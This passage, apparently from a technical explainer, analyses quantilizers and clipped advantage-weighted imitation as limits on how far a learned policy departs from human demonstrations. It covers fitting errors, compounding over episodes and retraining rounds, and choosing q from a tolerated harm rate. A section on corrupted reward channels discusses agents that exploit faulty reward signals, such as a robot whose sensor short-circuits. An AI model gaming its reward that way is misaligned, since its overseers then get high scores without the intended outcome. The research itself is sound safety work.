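For the same ratio limit, the clipped policy's KL divergence from μ is no higher than the quantilizer's. The clipped policy maximises expected advantage minus β times this KL divergence, so it scores at least as well as the quantilizer on that objective. Since its expected advantage is no higher than the quantilizer's, its KL divergence can't be higher either. In the five-action state, the KL divergence is 0.70 for the clipped policy and 1.26 for the quantilizer.

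The smaller divergence does not reduce the worst-case hidden cost, which depends only on the largest ratio, but it does preserve variety. The two most common actions make up 70% of the recorded behaviour. The quantilizer never takes either of them, while the clipped policy takes one or the other 19% of the time. This difference matters if people chose those actions for good reasons that the reward leaves out.

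A softer policy is also less sensitive to small errors in the critic. In the version of the courier's junction with two back-street lanes of equal return, an error just large enough to swap their ranks moves 80 percentage points of the 0.1-quantilizer's probability from one lane to the other. For the capped KL policy with a fixed q, a result by Levy and colleagues implies that if no advantage estimate changes by more than ε, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most ε/β. At β = 1, an error of 0.01 can move at most half a percentage point of probability. The bound is weaker at lower temperatures, and at β = 0.05 an error of 0.1 is enough to allow the largest change possible.

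Limited data may be another reason to prefer soft weights, though the evidence is mixed. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses about a tenth of the records, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the part of their error bound due to limited data grows roughly as q to the power −3/2. In their synthetic test, the best q depended on the size of the dataset. The humanoid results for CRR also suggest that filters can discard too much data. But a clipped policy with the same limit also concentrates its weights. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 10,000 records from the five-action state are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted records under the clipped policy and 2,700 under the 0.2-quantilizer.

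## Why a trained network can exceed the limit

The limit c/Z(s) holds for the weighted target, the policy that the loss would reach with unlimited data and no restriction on the policy's form. The program instead follows the *fitted policy*, the one its trained network represents. The fitted policy's likelihood ratios can far exceed this limit, even when every weight equals 1.

### One bell curve for two habits

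Suppose the couriers' vans often meet a bollard in the middle of a lane. Half the drivers steer left of it, at about −1 on the steering scale, and half steer right, at about +1. Within each group, steering is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A van hits the bollard if its steering is between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens about three times in ten million.

For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues use a policy that is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, in each state. If such a policy learns from these records with equal weights, the weighted target is μ itself, so the target's ratios are all 1. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't match μ's two. Maximum likelihood gives it the overall mean and standard deviation of the records, 0 and about 1. At 0, its density is 0.4 and μ's is about 8 × 10⁻²², so the ratio is about 5 × 10²⁰. The program hits the bollard 38% of the time,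 1.3 million times as often as the drivers do.

Unequal weights don't solve this. If steering left has a weight of 20 and steering right has a weight of 1, the target's largest ratio is 1.9. The fitted Gaussian then has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, and the program still hits the bollard 18% of the time.

The cause is the direction of the KL divergence. Weighted maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the target to the network, which is the average, under the target, of log(target/π). Actions that the target almost never takes contribute almost nothing to this average, however probable the network makes them. Giving very low probability to an action that the target does take increases it greatly. With equal weights, a narrow Gaussian around +1 alone would never exceed a ratio of 2, but its KL divergence is 99, compared with 1.6 for the wide Gaussian, so training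 leads to the wide one.

In the opposite direction, from the network to the target, the narrow Gaussian would have the lower divergence, 0.7 against 18. The KL penalty that defines the weighted target also runs in this direction, from the policy to μ, but the step that fits the network reverses it. Changing the fitting step is not an easy remedy, because Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that performance collapsed when they used the opposite KL divergence or more flexible distributions. They kept the Gaussian because they found that its restricted shape had a useful regularising effect.

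They also show the mismatch in a trained network. They ran AWAC on a simulated running robot, with records from programs that had learned several different tasks, and used a separate density model to estimate the weighted target in a randomly chosen state. The fitted Gaussian's mean was very far from the target's mean. An exact Gaussian fit to that state alone would match the target's mean, so part of the gap probably comes from other errors, such as those from fitting every state with one network.

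IQL's Gaussian can exceed the limit even when the recorded behaviour has only one peak, because its standard deviation is the same in every state. Suppose the drivers' steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a narrow street and 1 in an open yard, and the logs contain both equally often. The best-fitting shared standard deviation is 0.71. On the narrow street, the program's density half a unit from the usual steering angle is about 30,000 times the drivers'.

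Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that IQL's score fell by 14.6% when they changed whether this spread depends on the state. Their paper and the IQL paper describe different versions as the original.

### Policies with more than one peak

Newer methods often replace the Gaussian. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common replacements. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action by removing noise over several steps. A flow policy learns a velocity field that carries the noise to an action. Either can represent both groups of drivers, as can the mixture of five Gaussians in CRR.

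These policies greatly reduce the error at the bollard, but a small remaining error can still exceed a ratio limit. A policy with only 0.1% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the bollard about 3,500 times as often as the drivers do. A flow that continuously transforms one bell curve of noise into two groups always leaves some probability between them.

A more flexible policy may also be trained for a purpose other than reproducing a distribution close to μ. For example, Lu and colleagues train one flow to carry low-return behaviour towards high-return behaviour.

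With a short list of discrete actions, a network can give each action its own probability, so the problem of shape does not arise. The network can still exceed the limit because of how the records are spread over states.

### When no state repeats

The weighted target divides probability among the actions recorded in a state. To learn this division directly, a network needs several records from that state, which real logs rarely contain. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot with a 32-by-32-pixel camera. For a state to repeat exactly, each of the 1,024 pixels must have the same value as before.

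They analyse AWR under the assumption that each state in the data occurs with only one action. The contribution of such a state to the objective is

w · log π(a|s), with w > 0.

For discrete actions, log π(a|s) is at most zero, and it reaches zero when π(a|s) = 1. The best policy therefore always repeats the recorded action. This is true whether the weight is 0.05 or 20, so clipping the weights doesn't change the best policy.

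Suppose each of the 10,000 records at the courier's junction includes a slightly different camera image. A network that memorises the records crosses the rail yard in exactly the 100 states where a courier did. Its overall crossing rate is 1%, as in plain imitation, whereas the target with β = 1 and c = 20 would cross in 14.8% of cases. If the couriers had a 1% chance of crossing in each of those 100 states, the network's ratio there is 100, above the target's limit of 14.8.

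The weights then have no effect, and accidents are no more common over the recorded states as a whole than in the logs. The argument does not determine the policy for new images.

With continuous actions, the Gaussian's mean moves to the recorded action and its standard deviation shrinks to the smallest value allowed. If the drivers' steering has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the smallest allowed value is 0.001, the density ratio at the recorded action is 100 when that action is at the drivers' mean and about 9,000 when it is three standard deviations away. Without a minimum standard deviation, the ratio has no limit.

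Kozakowski and colleagues point out that a network must be large enough and train for long enough to memorise the data this way. A policy with a fixed standard deviation can't narrow around the action, but its mean still moves to it.

### How the weights fade during training

Even if the weights don't affect the final optimum, they affect how fast the network learns each record. Suppose a network has a separate adjustable number z for each state. The recorded action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and z starts at zero, which makes this probability 50%. If training follows the gradient in small steps, z satisfies

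z + exp(z) = 1 + wt,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. At t = 1, a record with weight 20 has a probability of 95%, while one with weight 0.05 has only 51%. At t = 1,000, the heavier record is above 99.99% and the lighter one has reached 98%. The fitted policy thus depends on when training stops.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256. The weights changed the classifications early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

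They had expected this from earlier theory about linear networks. When a boundary can separate all the training examples, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in deep networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a bound on test error that still depends on the weights when training stops after a finite number of steps.

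Byrd and Lipton restored some of the weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and with batch normalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. The weights' influence therefore depends on other training settings, and a developer can't calculate it from β and c alone.

A policy with discrete actions is a classifier that predicts an action from a state, so the effect of the weights could plausibly fade in weighted imitation too. Byrd and Lipton did not test weighted imitation, and they gave one weight to each class instead of a separate weight to each record.

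A network too small to memorise every record fits some states more accurately than others, and the records' weights determine which. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained to reach many goals improved when they were briefly retrained during use. Every few steps, the program selects recorded episodes that pass near the current state and have high estimated returns, then trains the policy on them for a few gradient steps. The gains suggest that the original policy was not the best available one for each state and goal. The retraining also moves the policy further towards high-return actions, so a limit calculated for the original policy no longer applies.

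Sharing one network between states is also the reason that PPO's clip does not strictly bound its policy ratio.

### Several actions for each state

Kozakowski and colleagues' remedy, Q-value weighted regression (QWR), draws several actions per state from the behaviour policy, scores them with a critic and imitates all of them with exponential weights. They prove that with an exact critic this leads to the weighted target in every recorded state, even if no state repeats.

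One demonstration of the problem uses a game in which each move flips one of N bits. Changing a 0 to a 1 earns a point and the reverse loses one, so the best score over five moves is 5. AWR's scores began to fall at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to gain even one point. QWR still did well at N = 30, where there are about five billion states.

The failure at large N fits the proof, but the proof can't fully explain the decline at N = 8. That game has only 1,280 states, and the programs collected 10,000 moves, so states must have repeated. QWR also differs from AWR in using a critic, which may account for part of its advantage both in this game and on simulated robots. After a million steps on the simulated humanoid task, QWR scored 5,675 and AWR scored 639.

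QWR also needs μ. When the program collects its own data, it can store the policy that chose each action. For fixed logs, Kozakowski and colleagues instead assumed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each recorded action. At the bollard, this blurred version of μ would steer between −0.5 and 0.5 about 11% of the time, before any weighting. Limiting the ratio relative to the blurred distribution therefore does little to limit it relative to the drivers' actual distribution.

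Filters such as CRR's binary variant avoid the one-action result differently, by giving some records a weight of zero. The network then has no recorded action to copy in those records' states, so its policy there depends on how it generalises from other states.

A policy's performance is often limited by how well it generalises to new states. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained IQL on fixed logs for six tasks, then let it continue learning through practice, comparing its actions with those of expert policies throughout. In many of the tasks, practice improved its accuracy in the states it visited itself but not in states from the logs. A Z(s) calculated from the logs can't limit the policy's ratios in states that the logs don't cover.

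### Acting on the mean

A program can also depart from its fitted policy when it acts. Cetin and colleagues evaluate AWAC by having the program take the mean of its Gaussian instead of sampling from it. At the bollard, the equally weighted policy has a mean of 0, so taking the mean would make the van hit the bollard every time instead of 38% of the time.

A program that always takes one exact continuous action has no finite ratio limit, but this can overstate the danger when behaviour has one peak and nearby actions have nearly the same cost. If the drivers' steering is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, they are within 0.005 of the mean about 4% of the time, so a program that always takes the mean chooses this range about 25 times as often as they do. We can use 25 as a ratio limit if we assume that costs are practically constant within ranges of that width.

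The assumption weakens the guarantee, which otherwise holds for any non-negative cost. It also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. For a robot with six joints that move independently, the same calculation gives 25⁶, or about 240 million.

With discrete actions, always taking the most probable one gives a finite ratio that may be higher or lower than before. At the junction with β = 1, the unclipped target gives the yard a probability of 77.7%, so the program would always cross it, with a ratio of 100. With a clip at 20, the back street is the most probable action at 48%, so the program would never cross the yard, and its largest ratio would be 4.2, below the target's limit of 14.8.

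Cetin and colleagues also tried drawing 50 actions from the fitted policy and taking the one with the highest critic value. This can multiply the fitted policy's ratios by up to 50. For IQL with large networks, it raised the average score in ant mazes from 65.2 to 77.2 but lowered the average on walking and running tasks from 88.1 to 72.3. They think this method helps when the logs cover many kinds of action, because the critic is then accurate over the policy's whole range of actions, and hurts when the logs are narrow.

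### Errors from finite data and small batches

A policy that fits the logs perfectly matches the frequencies in the logs, which can differ from the couriers' true frequencies. If the couriers take an action once in 10,000 decisions on average, a log of 10,000 records has an 8% chance of containing it three or more times. If it appears three times, a policy with a ratio of 10 relative to the log takes the action 30 times as often as the couriers do.

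Training introduces a further error when it normalises the weights within small batches. In Cetin and colleagues' version of AWAC, each record in a batch has the weight

w / (w + S),

where S is the sum of the other weights in the batch. This fraction can't exceed 1 and levels off once w is much larger than S, so it works like a soft clip whose threshold depends on the batch.

Suppose all the records come from the junction and β = 1. With one record per batch, every normalised weight is 1, so the program learns to imitate the couriers and crosses the yard 1% of the time. With 16 records per batch, the policy that maximises the average objective crosses about 14% of the time, and with 256 about 69%. The figure approaches the unclipped target's 77.7% only as the batch size grows without limit. For a log of this kind, the ratio cannot exceed the batch size. When batches mix many states, the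 ratio limit in each state also depends on the average of the normalised weights in that state.

Batches also affect the advantages. Kozakowski and colleagues standardise them over each batch and write that Peng and colleagues did the same for AWR. A batch mixes many states, so the advantages in a single state could have a much smaller or larger spread than those in the whole batch.

Cetin and colleagues tested whether batch-normalised weights caused AWAC to do badly on mixed data. Their alternative, ASAC, draws records with probability proportional to exp(A/β) and imitates the drawn records with equal weight. This removes the error from normalising within batches but leaves a small bias, because the program updates a record's stored advantage only when it draws that record.

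The comparison covered four simulated bodies and used records from programs that had learned different tasks. Cetin and colleagues scored each policy as a percentage of the best recorded return, averaged the scores for each body and added the four averages. They used five training runs for each setting. The table shows the totals for large networks of two designs.

| Network design | Critics | AWAC, batch-normalised weights | ASAC, direct sampling |
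|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 355.9 | 331.3 |
| Modern | 2 | 359.5 | 347.4 |
| Simple | 5 | 367.3 | 355.9 |
| Modern | 5 | 367.5 | 364.9 |

Direct sampling did no better in any row, and Cetin and colleagues conclude that the variance of AWAC's estimates did not limit its performance. Network size mattered much more. With two critics, AWAC scored 276.4 with the small networks common in earlier work and 355.9 with the large simple design.

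A larger network can come closer to the weighted target, but it can also memorise more records, and returns alone don't show which has happened. Direct sampling doesn't remove the one-action problem either, because drawing a record more often has the same effect on the average objective as giving it a larger weight.

### Higher returns without a limit

Park and colleagues compared weighted imitation with two other ways of obtaining a policy from a critic. One is best-of-N sampling from an imitator, with the critic choosing. The other adjusts the policy directly, using the critic's gradient to find better actions, and maximises the average of

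Q(s, m(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where m(s) is the policy's mean action and α sets the strength of the imitation term. Across 15,488 training runs, the gradient method was better than AWR or about as good in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The table shows six of them, all with IQL's critic. Each score is an average over different amounts of data and eight training runs.

| Task | AWR | Gradient method | Best of several samples |
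|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large ant maze with varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Park and colleagues suggest that AWR's results are weaker partly because all its weights are positive, so it may revert to unweighted imitation when data are limited, the problem Kozakowski and colleagues analysed. They also suggest that a few records can dominate training, since a record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². With β = 1/3 and a small dataset, the network overfitted severely.

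The remaining reason is that AWR's actions stay within the *convex hull* of the recorded actions, which is the set of their weighted averages. The gradient method can leave the hull to find actions that the critic rates more highly. Staying within the hull is therefore a restriction for a developer who wants to maximise returns, but it is too loose for one who wants a ratio limit, since the hull of −1 and +1 contains 0, where the van hits the bollard.

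Park and colleagues recommend always using the gradient method instead of weighted imitation, and their evidence supports this for raising returns. But the imitation term in the gradient method only penalizes departures from the records, and a sufficiently high critic value can outweigh that penalty. The gradient method therefore has no ratio limit even in theory, whereas the clipped weighted target has one, though a trained network may exceed it.

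## How the limit compounds over an episode and over rounds of training

Even if a network matched the weighted target exactly, the ratio limit would apply only to each decision separately. The limits can multiply over the many decisions a courier makes in a shift, and over the rounds of training if a developer retrains the program repeatedly.

### Ten skipped breaks

An *episode* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one shift. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. The environment treats the program and the couriers alike, so its part cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

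P_π(episode) / P_μ(episode) = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T) ≤ ρ^T,

where T is the number of steps and ρ is the ratio limit at each step.

Suppose the program also decides when couriers rest. Each shift has ten scheduled breaks, and the couriers skip each one independently with probability 0.3. Skipping one break is ordinary, but a courier who skips all ten may fall asleep at the wheel. The couriers skip all ten in 0.3¹⁰ of their shifts, or about 6 in a million. With a ratio limit of 2, the program may skip each break with probability up to 0.6. At that rate, it skips all ten in about 6 shifts in a thousand, 1,024 times as often as the couriers do.

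A familiar objection to quantilizers that choose one action at a time is that individually likely actions can form a plan that is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

A developer could try to make up for this with a stricter limit at each step. Keeping the ratio for a whole episode below 100 would require a limit per step of 1.58 for ten steps and 1.005 for a thousand. A limit of 1.005 corresponds to q = 99.5%, which is practically plain imitation.

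An episode reaches the maximum ratio of ρ^T only if the action at every step is at the limit, and most episodes stay well below it. In the five-action state with the clip at 6.5, the limit is 5 and the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio, is 0.70. Over ten such decisions the KL divergence adds up to 7, so a typical episode is about e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as likely as under μ, compared with a maximum of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

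### Harm in every state and harm on average

For some harms, the risk grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Let ε be a number such that, in every state, the couriers' next action causes harm with probability at most ε. By the one-step cost inequality, the program's next action causes harm with probability at most ε/q, where 1/q is the largest ratio limit in any state. Adding up T steps, the chance of any harm in the episode is at most

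Tε/q.

This is true whatever states the program reaches, because the bound of ε/q applies in all of them. If a trip has ten junctions, each with an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 and a ratio limit of 14.8, the program has an accident in at most 1 trip in 680. Multiplying the ratio limits instead would give a factor of about 500 billion, which is too large to bound the accident rate.

The skipped breaks do not meet the condition. After nine skipped breaks, the couriers skip the tenth with probability 0.3, so ε is at least 0.3 if we count the tenth skip as the harm. The bound Tε/q is then at least 6, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only if the couriers' choices are safe even in situations they rarely reach.

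Logs usually provide only an average over the states that the couriers visited, which is weaker information. Suppose a quarry road lies beyond three forks. At each fork, one courier in ten turns towards the quarry, and on the quarry road one in ten takes a bend too fast and crashes. The couriers crash in 1 trip in 10,000, which averages 1 crash per 40,000 decisions because each trip has four. With a ratio limit of 5, putting this average into the formula would suggest at most 1 crash in 2,000 trips. But the limit allows the program to make each of the four choices half the time, and it would then crash in 1 trip in 16. The average was low because the couriers rarely reached the quarry road, but the program goes there 125 times as often.

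The derivation of AWR has a similar gap. The improvement that Peng and colleagues want to maximise depends on the states the new policy visits. Those are hard to predict while the policy is still changing, so the derivation uses the states the behaviour policy visits instead. This approximation is good only while the two policies are close. The KL constraint has the same weakness, because it is also averaged over the behaviour policy's states.

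An average harm rate is sufficient if the developer limits visits to states as well as choices within them. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s. If

d_π(s) π(a|s) ≤ ρ d_μ(s) μ(a|s)

for every state and action, the cost inequality applies to harm averaged over time. In the quarry example, a limit of 5 on this ratio does keep crashes to 1 trip in 2,000.

With a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy under such a limit. That policy generally has to make some choices at random, and it can't simply draw from the best fraction of states, because a van can't reach a good street without driving through others. The total cost also has to be a sum of costs for separate states and actions. A harm that comes from a combination, like the ten skipped breaks, counts only if the state records how many breaks the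 driver has skipped.

### Selecting whole shifts

Another approach weights whole episodes instead of single actions. Every action in a shift gets the same weight, min(exp(A/β), c), where A is the shift's return minus the average return. A single normaliser Z, the average weight over all shifts, replaces the separate Z(s) for each state. In the target distribution, no shift is more than c/Z times as likely as it was for the couriers, however many steps it has.

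A filter works the same way. If the firm keeps the best 10% of shifts, the likelihood ratio for a whole shift is at most 10, so the rate of ten skipped breaks can rise from 6 in a million to at most 60 in a million. This limit requires no assumption about individual states. But the filter discards 90% of the records, including every good decision in a mediocre shift.

However, the limit applies to a distribution over whole shifts, and a network that imitates the selected shifts step by step may not reproduce that distribution. It learns how often each action occurs in each state among the selected records, so the shifts it generates may combine those actions differently from the selected ones.

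One cause is that the program's state can leave out what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose the shifts with the most deliveries are those in which the courier skipped at least five breaks. These make up 15% of the couriers' shifts, so selecting them gives a limit of 6.7. In the selected shifts, couriers skipped 54% of their breaks on average. If the state doesn't include the number of breaks already skipped, the program learns to skip each break with probability 0.54. It then skips all ten in about 2 of every 1,000 shifts, which is about 355 times the couriers' rate. Adding the count to the state solves this problem, and in a fully predictable environment the program then reproduces the selected distribution exactly.

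Memory does not help when luck affects which shifts the filter selects. Suppose one courier in ten takes a short cut across a tidal causeway. Half the time the causeway is dry, and the courier arrives on time. Otherwise the courier has to wait for the tide, and only the one in ten who speed afterwards arrive on time. Couriers who take the main road never arrive on time. The firm keeps the on-time trips, which are 5.5% of all trips, so the limit on the likelihood ratio for a whole trip is 1/0.055, or about 18.2.

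Every selected trip used the causeway, and every selected driver who had to wait then sped. The program therefore always takes the causeway and always speeds after a wait:

| Trip: causeway, wait, speeding | Share of trips | Ratio to the couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 0.5% | 1 |
| Selected trips | 9.1% | 18.2 |
| Program trained on the selected trips | 50% | 100 |

The causeway was dry in 91% of the selected trips, but it is dry on only half of the program's trips. No policy can reproduce the selected trips, because no policy can change the tides. The chance that the filter would select a trip fell from 55% to 10% once the driver had to wait. That drop multiplies the limit of 18.2 by 5.5, which gives the ratio of 100. In a longer trip, each further piece of bad luck can multiply the ratio again.

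The firm can avoid this by selecting couriers instead of trips. It ranks the couriers by average return, draws one at random from the top-ranked couriers who together account for 10% of shifts, and has the program imitate that courier for an entire shift. No courier's share of shifts rises more than tenfold, so no sequence of events becomes more than ten times as likely. But the program needs enough records of each courier to imitate them separately, and errors in that imitation can still compound.

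### Choosing one goal and keeping to it

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a guarantee for an agent that also makes its random choice once. In the environments they study, some states are *corrupt*, meaning that the reward the agent observes there differs from the true one. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can't tell which states are corrupt.

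Their quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random, with equal chances, from all those with an observed reward of at least b, goes there and stays. The guarantee concerns *regret*, the true reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy that knows the true rewards. If a share x of the states is corrupt, the average regret per step in the long run is at most

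1 − (1 − √x)²,

provided that b = 1 − √x. With 0.1% of the states corrupt, this is about 0.06.

For the proof, Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough that, for any b, at most a share b of the states has a reward below b. At least a share 1 − b of the states then qualifies for the draw, and at most x/(1 − b) of the qualifying states are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt states have a true reward of zero and the others have exactly b, so the expected true reward is at least b(1 − x/(1 − b)). This expression is largest at b = 1 − √x, which gives the formula.

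This is the cost inequality with a different trusted distribution, one that is uniform over states. For x = 0.1% the ratio limit is 1/(1 − b), or about 32, so the chance of ending up in a corrupt state rises from 0.1% to at most 3.2%. Since the agent draws only once, the limit holds for the whole run.

Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that regret can be close to 1, the worst possible, both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Randomising each action does not protect the agent as well as the single draw does. In their example, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. With a hundred actions, an agent that mostly explores at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while the quantilising agent chooses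 the two states with equal probability.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, so nothing it does is irreversible, and it must be able to stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition typically fails outside toy problems. Long-run average regret also leaves out what happens during the initial wandering, when a real van might cross the rail yard at the wrong moment.

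Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that can't stay in one place. The agent finds policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, with every state in a set contributing a minimum amount. It then picks a state at random from these sets and follows the corresponding policy. Sampling from all policies with a high observed reward would not work, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. If the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, the contributions are small and the bound is weak. Everitt and colleagues say this version is impractical because of the data and computation it would need.

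They also tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, with b = 0.8 for the quantilising agent.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary Q-learning | Quantilising agent | An even draw from the goal and corrupt tiles |
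|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With several goal tiles, the results are close to what an even draw would give, but with one goal tile the agent did far worse than chance can explain. The test also didn't meet the assumption that high rewards are common, because the empty tiles had a reward of only 0.1, so it illustrates the idea more than it confirms the bound.

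### When the program supplies its own data

Retraining multiplies the ratio, as a long episode does. If the first policy has a ratio limit ρ relative to the couriers, and the second has the same limit relative to data from the first, the second can be ρ² times as likely as the couriers to take some action. After K rounds, the factor can be ρ^K.

Without a clip, and with the critic's values held fixed, K rounds at temperature β have the same target as one round at β/K, because the exponential weights multiply, so ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1. At the courier's junction with β = 1 and c = 20, the program crosses the rail yard in 14.8% of cases after the first round. If the firm then retrains the program on its own choices, with their average return as the new baseline, the figure rises to 87% after the second round and 99.9% after the third. The clip threshold stays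 at 20, but each later round applies it to data in which crossing the yard is already more common.

AWR normally has no original demonstrations to stay close to, because Peng and colleagues start with a random policy and an empty buffer. Even if a developer filled the buffer with couriers' records, 2,000 new steps per round would replace all 50,000 in 25 rounds. The buffer slows the drift because each new policy is limited relative to a mixture of the last 25 policies. With a ratio limit of 2, the largest possible ratio then grows by about 6% per round instead of doubling, but it can still exceed 400 after a hundred rounds.

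In AWAC, the buffer starts with the existing data and adds the program's own episodes without removing anything, so the share of original data shrinks but never reaches zero. In the simulated hand tasks of Nair and colleagues, the existing data consisted of 25 human demonstrations and 500 episodes from a policy trained by imitation, so people had produced less than 5% of the starting episodes.

Keeping the demonstrations in the mixture therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting limit. Suppose a share α of each round's data in a state comes from the original demonstrations and the rest from the latest policy. If r is the largest ratio to the demonstrations so far, the next round can raise it to

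ρ(α + (1 − α)r).

This settles at a finite value only if α is greater than 1 − 1/ρ. With ρ = 5, more than 80% of the data has to be original. The table compares several choices over ten rounds, with ρ = 5 in each round:

| Data for each round | Largest possible ratio to the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The latest policy only | 9.8 million |
| Half demonstrations, half the latest policy | 25,000 |
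| Everything so far, with equal amounts from each round | 1,001 |
| 90% demonstrations, 10% the latest policy | 9 |
| Demonstrations only | 5 |

These are worst cases for a single state, and an action's ratio can't exceed one divided by its probability under the couriers. In the last row, the program can still use new experience to train the critic, as long as the policy imitates only the demonstrations. It can then get better at choosing among the couriers' actions, but it can't learn an action that they never took.

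Nair and colleagues designed AWAC partly to let the policy move away from the original data. They found that methods with a stricter constraint improved slowly during practice. Those methods fit an explicit model of the behaviour in the data, and the model fitted worse as new data arrived. AWAC doesn't use such a model, and it limits how far each policy moves from all the data collected so far.

A limit relative to recent data is still useful if the firm can observe the harm. Suppose a new policy makes 10,000 decisions at the junction without an accident. The firm can then be 95% confident that the accident rate there is below about 3 in 10,000 and, with a ratio limit of 5, that the next policy's rate will be below about 15 in 10,000. The firm can stop retraining if the measured rate becomes too high. For harms too rare or too slow to show up between rounds, the firm can rely only on the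 couriers' original rate, and the factor that multiplies that rate can grow with every round.

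## How to build and check a limit set in advance

AWR, CRR and IQL fix a clip threshold, so the limit on the likelihood ratio depends on the data. A developer who wants a guarantee must instead start by deciding how much harm is acceptable, then choose q accordingly and build a policy whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/q.

### Choosing q

Let ε be the rate at which the demonstrators' decisions cause harm, and δ the highest rate that the developer accepts from the program. The program's rate is at most ε/q, so the guarantee requires

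q ≥ ε/δ.

The couriers have an accident once in 100,000 decisions at the junction. If the firm accepts one in 10,000 decisions, q has to be at least 0.1. If it wants at most one accident in 10,000 trips, and each trip has ten such junctions, q has to be 1, because the couriers already have that many accidents. When the couriers' accident rate, ε, is above the rate the firm accepts, δ, no value of q works. MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

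*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the same rule to errors in the utility estimates. If the average overestimate under the trusted distribution μ is at most 0.1 points and the developer tolerates 1 point, the agent can select from the top 10% (q = 0.1). A developer who knows the critic's root-mean-square error σ under μ can calculate a second bound. The average squared ratio under μ is at most 1/q, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error under the new policy is at most σ/√q. With σ = 0.2 and q = 0.01, this bound is 2 points, while the first bound, using the same 0.1-point average overestimate, is 10 points.

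### How much data the base rate needs

If each decision independently causes harm with probability ε, the chance of no harm in n decisions is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This equals 5% when ε ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A log of n decisions without harm therefore supports ε ≤ 3/n with 95% confidence, and the firm needs about 300,000 such decisions to support a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. If one decision in the log caused harm, the bound rises to about 4.74/n and the firm needs about 474,000 decisions.

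Combining the two requirements gives n = 3/(qδ). With δ at 1 in 10,000, the firm needs 300,000 decisions for q = 0.1 and three million for q = 0.01. In both cases the top fraction q contains 30,000 records. If the firm fixed its ranking before looking at the records, those 30,000 would be enough to support the rate of 1 in 10,000. The ratio limit therefore adds nothing for a visible harm and a single fixed ranking, but it lets the same log cover every ranking, including one from a critic that the firm trained on that log or retrains next year.

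The decisions also have to be independent. If 50 couriers made all 300,000 decisions and recklessness is a personal trait, the log may provide little more information than 50 independent observations. That would support only the claim that fewer than 6% of couriers are reckless.

When costs can vary in size, a tighter bound is sometimes possible. Under a ratio limit of 1/q, the highest possible expected cost is the average over the costliest fraction q of the demonstrators' decisions, which is called the conditional value at risk. If every decision costs exactly £1 in fuel, the cost inequality gives a bound of £10 at q = 0.1, but the costliest tenth averages £1. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) presents a method for choosing prompts for language models that computes upper bounds on this average from a sample, at a chosen confidence level. A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution's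 shape needs a known maximum cost, because an unseen cost could be far higher than any in the sample.

### Keeping the best demonstrations

The simplest construction ranks the demonstrations by return, keeps the top fraction q and clones them, which means training a policy to imitate them with equal weights. Carey used it in the three tests with faulty rewards:
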